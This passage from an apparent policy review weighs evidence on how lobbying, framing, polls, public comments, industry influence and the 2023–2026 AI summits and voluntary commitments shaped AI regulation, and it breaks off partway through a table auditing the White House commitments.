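It also isn't clear that every kind of story works. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports a series of trials with emails about substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender told a story about their own experience or motives. In later trials, the sender told someone else's story, and legislators opened the email, replied and clicked less often. The Robert Williams narrative was also someone else's story, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. The subject, the sender or the control message might explain the difference. Pugel, Long and colleagues, in *Profiles of policymaker engagement with scientific communication*, note that there is little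 recent evidence on how legislators handle email.

### Briefings and meetings

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, studied behaviour closer to voting. A staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus gave legislators one-to-one briefings on randomly selected bills about veterans. The briefings were technical and nonpartisan. Legislators were 60 per cent more likely to cosponsor a bill, meaning add their names to it as supporters, if it had been randomly selected for a briefing. The staff member gave a critical briefing on one bill that had a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill and to vote for it.

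So information can change legislators' positions, at least on a subject where few of them have strong prior views or angry donors. Frontier AI was somewhat like this in 2021 but is much less so now. Zelizer also found that the effects were largest when the briefer and the legislator were similar, and a caucus employee has a standing with legislators that neither an AI company's lobbyist nor a safety group can count on.

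The briefings also polarised legislators, convincing those already inclined to support a bill but not those unlikely to support it. This is close to Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy to allies. It suggests that the sponsors of a frontier AI bill would gain more from briefing undecided members on their own side than from trying to persuade committed opponents.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether political donations help people get meetings with policymakers. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often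 when the office knew it would be meeting donors.

The design isolates the effect of the donor label, because the visitors in both groups were donors. It doesn't show that the meetings changed anything. These donors also gave much less than those behind the AI super PACs. Larger sums presumably bring more access, but super PAC money reaches candidates indirectly and can also threaten them, so the relationship differs from that of a local supporter asking for a half-hour meeting. Together with Zelizer's result, the experiment makes it plausible that money brings a meeting and that the meeting brings information that moves a legislator who was already leaning that way, though neither experiment tested the whole sequence.

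### The distraction argument

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and misinformation object to the catastrophic-risk frame because they think it distracts from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the complaint that talk of extinction "hijacks" the conversation, so that regulators, academics and funders neglect serious present harms. It adds that some on the other side dispute that the catastrophic-risk camp has more resources.

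Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk, which they take to mean human extinction, has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame public discussion around future risks.
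- It leads politicians to write bills about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues think the claims are largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion, at least as well as warnings of doom do. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives also dominated discussion of their products, usually by playing down the risks. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as stated, because attention and money aren't always zero-sum. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data, for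 instance, might do little about extinction.

Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training, so the group is hardly neutral. Readers can check their reasoning, though, and its weak point is the inference from trends in attention. Much of their case rests on the finding that attention to present harms held steady or grew while attention to extinction also grew. The extinction warnings may still have been a distraction, because present harms might have received even more attention without them. Testing this requires a comparison group that never heard the warnings.

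Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made such a comparison among members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey respondents, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

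Each participant in a treatment group read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, a second about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

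The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines relative to the control group. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P value sets a stricter test to allow for the number of hypotheses tested, 69 of which Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
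| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
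| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the effects on those risks should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. That result deserves more notice than the paper's title would suggest, but the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Judging from the unadjusted P value, Study 3's data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they fit poorly with a drop as big as the one in Study 2.

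Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is a reason to doubt that headlines about extinction will make it the public's main worry about AI, or that they displace other worries.

The experiment is limited because participants could give every risk a nine on the rating scale without having to choose between them. Distraction is a claim about scarce things, such as hours of a committee's time, research grants and space on a front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open whether it happens in institutional agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at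 the expense of alertness to present problems.

The critics' reply is therefore serious, and it fits Baumgartner and Jones's premise that Congress has limited attention. An editor who runs one AI story a day, or a committee with time for one AI bill, may well have to choose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the *Nature* editorial by arguing that we can care about both short-term and long-term risks and the connections between them. That is a good answer about what people should care about, but it doesn't settle what a busy committee will do. A direct test would give editors or legislative staff a fixed number of slots to fill and randomly vary whether the candidates include extinction stories.

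### How the wording of a poll changes the answer

Polls on California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest AI models, show how much a proposal's description can affect support when most people know little about it. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about a law requiring developers of advanced AI to "conduct safety tests" and making them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Fifty-nine per cent supported it and 20 per cent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, asked about a law that could make "small startup companies" pay large fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". Twenty-eight per cent supported it and 46 per cent opposed it.

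Each question leaves out what the other side thinks matters most, since the institute's wording omits costs and the Chamber's omits catastrophe. The Chamber's reference to start-ups is also misleading, because the bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. These were separate polls rather than one experiment, so differences in sampling and timing may explain part of the gap. But a 31-point difference in support is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

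The institute later ran a poll with wording it had worked out with Dean Ball, a researcher and prominent critic of the bill. Again, far more respondents supported the bill than opposed it. This is better evidence than either side's own poll, because neither could bias the wording without the other noticing. But it still measures the reactions of people who have just been told about the bill, and their opinions may change during an advertising campaign or have no effect on how they vote.

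In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who favour stronger rules, tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that existential risk ranked last because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. As supporting evidence, they cite internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley Park summit and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

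The team works for campaigning and policy organisations that want the public to mobilise, and a ranking of messages by appeal is weak evidence of whether anyone later rings a legislator. The proposed explanations come from general psychology, and the message test doesn't show which is right. Still, the ranking agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms, even though the two teams had different aims and methods.

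Trippenbach and colleagues almost reverse the distraction argument by recommending that campaigners use everyday concerns to create demand for structural measures that would also reduce catastrophic risk. It is doubtful that the demand would transfer. A child-safety law may fully satisfy a parent who is angry about chatbots, and it would be much easier to pass. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing people a message about children, then asking them to choose between a child-safety bill and a frontier-model bill.

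### What a lottery cannot assign

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled little besides the message. That is enough to show that a briefing can win cosponsors, or that labeling people as donors can get them a meeting, without guessing at anyone's motives. This is an advantage over the rest of the evidence on AI policy, where the people who lobby, donate or speak out chose to do so.

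Experiments can't explain the decisions that matter most, which individual officials often make. One governor vetoed SB 1047, and one president revoked the 2023 executive order. Researchers can't randomly assign governors to hear from venture capitalists, and an average effect across thousands of legislators wouldn't show why a particular official made a particular decision.

Private lobbying is out of reach of experiments for a different reason. A company that expects its lobbying to work doesn't want to withhold it from a random half of the legislature, and is even less willing to publish the results. Legislators also talk to each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Democratic state lawmakers from across the country belong to a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", where they share and adapt bill language and compare notes on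 industry pressure. If an experimenter briefed one member, the rest might soon learn what was said. The comparison group would then have received the treatment too, and the experiment would understate its effect. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, sensibly studied cues and group deliberation among legislators alongside staff briefings, but outside researchers can't do this for private chats they don't know about.

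Unlike these experiments, campaigns also last for years and meet opposition. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines in one sitting. The legislative offices in Schiff and Schiff's study received a think tank's email, but no opposing email followed. In Tullock's contest model, the value of one side's effort depends on what its opponent spends, so an effect measured without opposition may shrink or disappear once a well-funded opponent responds.

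## Coded documents, interviews and surveys of policymakers

Researchers who study policymaking without experiments either code tweets, testimony and public comments, meaning they sort them into categories, or ask officials and experts what they have seen. Both methods can show who talks to policymakers and which arguments policymakers repeat, but it is much harder to show that policymakers repeat those arguments because of the people who talked to them.

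### What Congress hears from the public and from witnesses

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines whether the public draws Congress's attention to AI, and whether this depends on how people frame it. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to mark each item for three frames: innovation (AI as a source of economic growth), competition (AI as a contest between countries) and ethics. He used time-series models to test whether one group's attention rises with another's, or shortly after it.

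In a week when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI than their baseline. When Congress's tweeting rose by a similar amount, the public tweeted only about 2 per cent more, so the public seems to lead Congress. The results differ by how the tweets framed AI.

| What the public tweeted about | Change in Congress's tweets on the same subject | P value |
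| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in general | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side, and that people who tweet about bias or surveillance have no particular influence. The estimates support a weaker claim, because those for innovation and ethics are so uncertain that chance could explain the gap between them.

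The study's main weakness is that it defines the public as people who put #AI in a tweet. They are an unusual group, and Schiff thinks this explains why they were so interested in innovation. A product launch or a scandal could also prompt policymakers and the public to discuss AI in the same week without either influencing the other. None of his three frames isolates catastrophic risk, which Congress rarely debated before ChatGPT.

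Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, categorising the 21 witnesses and examining 15 hours of testimony for recurring themes. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Participants told stories about what AI had done and would do, and used them to argue for some kinds of governance and to make others look infeasible or even anti-American.

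Thematic analysis depends heavily on who codes the material, and only one person coded this testimony. Leach starts from the view that AI models copy rather than learn and that "AI" is largely a marketing term, so someone who disagrees might sort the same testimony differently. The witness list also shows only whom the senators invited, not whom they believed, and a list full of industry witnesses was compatible with both a strict proposal and its failure. At the first hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested licensing the most capable models. The subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing regime that September, but Congress never enacted it.

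### The channels of industry influence

Much lobbying goes unrecorded. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) tried to learn about it through 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer and to people at universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans, and no interviewee worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two members of the team coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

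Four channels came up most often. Wei and colleagues use "agenda-setting" more narrowly than political scientists usually do, to mean only what industry does.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote some problems, goals or measures over others, and officials may adopt them. | A developer publishes its own safety policy, which becomes the starting point for regulation. |
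| Advocacy | 13 | Companies deal with officials directly to inform or persuade them. | A lobbyist meets a legislator privately or at a dinner. |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who may then influence officials. | A company funds a laboratory or supplies the computing power it needs. |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials are able to learn. | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. |

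Seven experts also mentioned status, for example when an elected official defers to engineers or wants to be seen with a famous chief executive. Only four thought donations and gifts were already important, but this figure is out of date because the AI super PACs came later. The experts disagreed about the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act.

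Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those said that legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This fits poorly with Stigler's theory that incumbents seek regulation to keep out rivals, but the sample included no venture investors, start-ups or open-weight developers, the groups that most often accuse companies of doing so. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices made law, so that they change little while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 later wrote such practices into law but largely spared small competitors.

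The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel was important after seeing it on a list, not how often companies use it or how often it works. Wei and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through referrals, and experts who study corporate influence may be quicker to see it. But the interviewees were more cautious than the counts suggest, and most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues say capture requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it, and interviews with outsiders can't establish either one.

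### The "race with China" frame

Wei and colleagues describe one form of agenda-setting as the claim that the United States must not regulate general-purpose AI if it wants to win an "arms race" with China. Their sources were an interviewee and press coverage, but developers have also made versions of this claim in writing. In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to a White House request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI argued that burdensome state laws on American companies would benefit China, and asked for federal relief from them along with a voluntary partnership with the government. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would do so anyway.

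Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same rivalry, asking for tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI laboratories and government testing of models for national security risks. Framing AI as a race can therefore support some kinds of regulation as well as deregulation.

As an argument against safety rules, the frame needs four claims to be true:

- The leading country in AI gains military and economic power that others can't easily take back.
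- The proposed rule would slow American developers significantly.
- Chinese developers would not slow down too.
- Losing ground to China would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

If all four hold, the case is serious even for someone who worries mainly about catastrophe, because the most dangerous models would then come from developers beyond the reach of American law, and the United States would have less power to respond. The argument is strongest against a pause, or a licence that takes many months to get. It is very weak against incident reporting, which needs some staff time from a large developer and shouldn't delay a model much.

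Legal scholar Gilad Abiri attacks the frame in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that deregulation will not bring a lasting lead, faster innovation or greater security. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards to stay ahead may do so for only months. He also thinks that clear rules can encourage investment, and that unregulated models will give adversaries tools for disinformation and biological weapons. If every country deregulates because it fears the others, they all become more vulnerable.

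The shrinking gap is a good reason to doubt that any lead will last, but a country that is barely ahead also has more to fear from a delay. Performance on general tests is a poor guide to military use. Abiri is more convincing on the fourth claim, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers Americans whichever country trained it. His remedy is less complete, because showing that everyone would be safer with rules doesn't show that one country would be safer if it adopted them alone, although some rules may be worth having anyway.

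It is also unclear how far industry created the competition frame. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets about competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter between 2017 and 2019. So politicians were using this language years before the 2025 submissions, and public tweeting had no detectable effect on their use of it. But this doesn't rule out industry influence. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, was an early supporter of the frame, and Leach points out that its chair was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Companies probably both taught politicians the argument and learned that politicians already liked it.

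### Evidence in public comments

When a federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite and consider public comments. Many scholars worry about "information capture", where companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only companies can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 40 dockets from 10 agencies (a docket is the public file on a proposed rule or request for information). They started with 13,698 comments and removed mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664.

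An AI model extracted the citations from each comment. On documents the researchers had annotated by hand, it found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their type. The researchers sorted the citations into research, legal sources, government documents and websites, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Companies included fewer citations than every other type of commenter except individuals. Trade associations included about 1.7 times as many as companies, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research papers roughly eight times as often as companies. About 42 per cent of all research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Industry was not unusual in citing its own work. 38 commenters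 made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as companies and trade associations.

These results count against the simplest version of information capture. Tran and colleagues go further, describing civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices before a regulator, and companies as "issue advocates", who narrow them. Citation counts can't establish that. An advocacy group could cite forty papers that all support the same position, and the researchers did not examine what each citation was for. A company that cites nothing may still be the only one that knows how its model behaves, a problem Wei and colleagues call information management.

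Looking at companies alone may understate the evidence industry supplies. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that associations make the formal case while companies rely on their own authority. They also excluded supplementary attachments, where some companies may put their technical evidence.

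### Why early agreement between the parties narrowed

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked why Democrats and Republicans in American states agreed so much on AI policy at first. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. They also used votes, testimony and debates to trace four cases of AI regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

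Sixty-five per cent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73 per cent saw its social and ethical risks as a major concern. The parties did not differ significantly on starting immediately, but the sample contained only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a real gap of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The larger differences are more reliable. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

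Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers", features of a proposal that can make legislators divide by party.

**How sponsors define the problem.** A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias existed, the Republican sponsor argued instead that no one could see how the software weighed its factors. The legislature dropped the bias requirement, kept public access to the software's documents and passed the bill unanimously.

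**Choice of policy tool.** In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Both parties supported the law. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

Colorado's 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, six academics supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans voted for that bill, even though it was a stricter kind of regulation than the insurance bill.

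The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so legislators didn't treat it only as policing policy, an area where the parties already had fixed positions.

The last trigger leads to subsystem shopping, which means attaching an issue to whichever subsystem, or specialist policy community, offers the best chance of success. Unlike venue shopping, it can happen within a single institution. For example, one legislature may treat a bill as a matter of policing, education or technology in general. AI suits this tactic because people use it in so many fields, and in its early years it had no subsystem of its own.

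The Idaho case also resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the bill and campaigned for it. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the software made that easier. The American Civil Liberties Union gave testimony that helped the bill, but for different reasons, describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid. An industry that AI threatens may therefore persuade Republicans to support regulation.

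Jacobson and colleagues attribute the later decline in agreement to the loss of these conditions. AI became tied to subjects on which each party has a settled position, especially race. Legislators had first asked companies to notify people, but later sought stronger duties. Developers, who had lobbied haphazardly, became better organised. Some of the early agreement was also shallow. Democrats may have accepted a notification law as a first step, while Republicans accepted it because it imposed little and implicitly approved the use of AI.

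This account is plausible, but the evidence for change over time is limited. The case studies end in 2022, before most of the decline. Illinois fits the account, but in Colorado the party-line vote came a year before the bipartisan one, which suggests that a bill's subject mattered more than its date. The researchers also studied only bills that passed, so they could not tell whether the same triggers caused others to fail. The four triggers explain conflict between parties better than conflict within one, such as the Republican White House's objection to a Republican's frontier AI bill in Utah.

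### From "industry said it" to "industry caused it"

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues for the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, examines industry influence on AI regulation. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers analysed 100 news stories published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted 27 patterns of corporate capture. Two of the most common were "narrative capture", which means attempts to change officials' positions with claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

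The 249 cases are a useful catalogue of tactics, but they do not measure how much influence companies had, partly because of how the news stories were chosen. Companies and governments were bound to meet during the four events, and reporters were watching. Journalists write about lobbying when it looks important or improper, so ordinary meetings that changed nothing rarely appear. Ten stories about the same campaign are evidence of only one campaign. To estimate influence, a study would also need to cover quieter periods and cases in which companies lobbied and lost, and to code safety groups and civil rights groups the same way.

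The coders' judgement is a separate problem. When an executive says that a rule would stifle innovation, a coder has to decide whether this is capture or simply an argument, and the executive may be right about that rule. Capture also requires an outcome that harms the public, which a coder can't see in the quotation. Having several coders wouldn't solve this, because people trained on the same list can agree on a label and all be wrong about what the remark achieved. The things that are easiest to code also tend to reveal the least about influence. Tran and colleagues' four coders agreed completely on the labels in a small trial, but they had the easier task of deciding what counts as a citation.

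Researchers can ask legislators whom they listen to, and in Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. But about 98 per cent of those emailed did not reply. If legislators with strong views about technology companies were more likely to answer, the survey would overstate the gap between the parties. Even an accurate ranking would not show whether listening to companies turns legislators against regulation. Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that a legislator may listen to companies after already deciding that regulation is a bad idea.

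The AI Action Plan raises the same difficulty for a whole administration. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Jeloka and Yashiro, 2025) addresses the plan, the technology industry and civil society. Any comparison of the comments with the finished plan has to allow for what the White House already wanted. Trump had revoked Biden's order and called for a plan to sustain American dominance in AI before the companies sent their comments in March 2025. A company that asked for lighter rules and got them may have changed the president's mind, supplied the details of a policy he already favoured, or made no difference.

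Tran and colleagues cite research on other federal rules by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Love argues that agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court, including comments from well-resourced groups that they then reject. Finding a company's argument in an official document is therefore weak evidence that the company got what it wanted.

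Better evidence of a company's influence would be a dated draft, the company's specific request to change it, and a later version that includes the change, particularly if the official in charge had previously resisted. Even then, researchers would have to check whether other groups had asked for the same thing. Failed lobbying campaigns matter just as much. In 2025, companies and investors argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed freeze on those laws. Coders could find many examples of "narrative capture" in that campaign, but the examples wouldn't explain the vote.

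## Case study: open letters, summits and voluntary commitments

In 2023, a little over seven months passed between an open letter on AI safety and a summit of 28 countries on the subject. Governments, companies and campaigners published dated statements at most stages, so some claims about who influenced whom can be checked.

### From two letters to Bletchley Park

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major developer stopped, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, that year. The letter's organisers also wanted new regulators,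 audits, liability rules and tracking of large computing clusters, but these proposals got much less press coverage.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so people who would not have accepted a pause could sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed.

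Some links to the British government are on the public record. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met those three executives on 24 May, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. After the statement came out, Sunak said the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and a week later he announced the summit. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new AI taskforce. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* in April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, another investor, became one of the two leaders of the summit's preparation.

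The people worried about extreme risks clearly had access, but it is much less certain that the letters gave it to them. Sunak discussed existential threats six days before the one-sentence statement appeared, so the statement can't have introduced him to the idea, though the March letter might have. A week after that letter, his government published a white paper that proposed no new AI regulator, and by late May his office was talking about existential threats. Other events that spring could also explain the shift. GPT-4 came out, the companies were making their own case in private, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected scientists, left Google to warn about AI. Sunak also wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Some of the experts around the government had philanthropic funding, but that doesn't show what changed Sunak's mind.

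### Four summits

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | India AI Impact Summit |
| Stated purpose | Understand the risks of frontier AI and coordinate a response | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | Benefits for "people, planet and progress" |
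| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, UK and China |
| Agreed on frontier risk | Recognised possible catastrophic harm and backed a scientific report; a smaller group, without China, supported government testing | Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk; 16 companies promised safety frameworks | Noted earlier commitments and added no new limits | Set no limits; companies promised data on AI use and tests in more languages |
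| Declined to sign | None of the countries attending | China did not sign the ministers' statement | US and UK | None of the leading AI powers |

The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the content on frontier risk shrank to very little.

Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, treats the change from "safety" to "action" as the best illustration of how political interest rises and falls. She quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who told the Paris summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also made roughly the same argument as Stigler's theory of regulation, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

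Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address national security enough, so the two refusals were not both rejections of AI safety.

Whittlestone suggests that new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition might explain the shift. Trump's return to office explains Vance's speech but not the word "action" in the summit's title, which France had chosen before the American election of November 2024. The agenda had also begun to widen much earlier. On Bletchley's first day, Kamala Harris, then vice president, said in London that a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. Six months later, the hosts in Seoul put innovation and inclusivity beside safety.

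The change of government in July 2024 only partly explains why the AI safety agenda lost ground in Britain, because one of the agenda's organisers kept his access to government. The new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, to write its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mostly about growth.

Host priorities explain the titles best, since the host picks the name and most of the programme. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and India wanted to talk about access for developing countries. Competition explains the mood in Paris better than it explains the title. Only three weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the leading American ones. Lobbying is the hardest explanation to test, because governments negotiated the texts in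 private. European developers had reasons to welcome the change, but that isn't evidence that they caused it.

Some of the complaints about Bletchley were also fair. More than 100 unions and civil society groups called it a missed opportunity that left out the people whom AI already affected. Most countries have no frontier developer, so a summit about controlling frontier models offered them little to do. These critics mostly wanted to widen the agenda, not to remove frontier risk from it. In Paris, though, the wider agenda left little room for frontier risk. Summit agendas are short, and this looks like the competition for attention that the survey experiments on distraction couldn't measure, although here extinction risk was the topic that lost attention.

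Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. In June 2025 its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the centre's job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The work therefore changed less than the new names suggest. Both institutes survived by doing something their governments wanted anyway, which is close to Whittlestone's advice to safety advocates to look for policies that "genuinely serve" other goals.

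### The White House commitments and their audit

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had disclosed by the end of 2024.

| Promise | Main finding |
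| --- | --- |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests covering every listed risk |
| Share information about risks | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic documented sharing with the government |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 11 companies scored zero |
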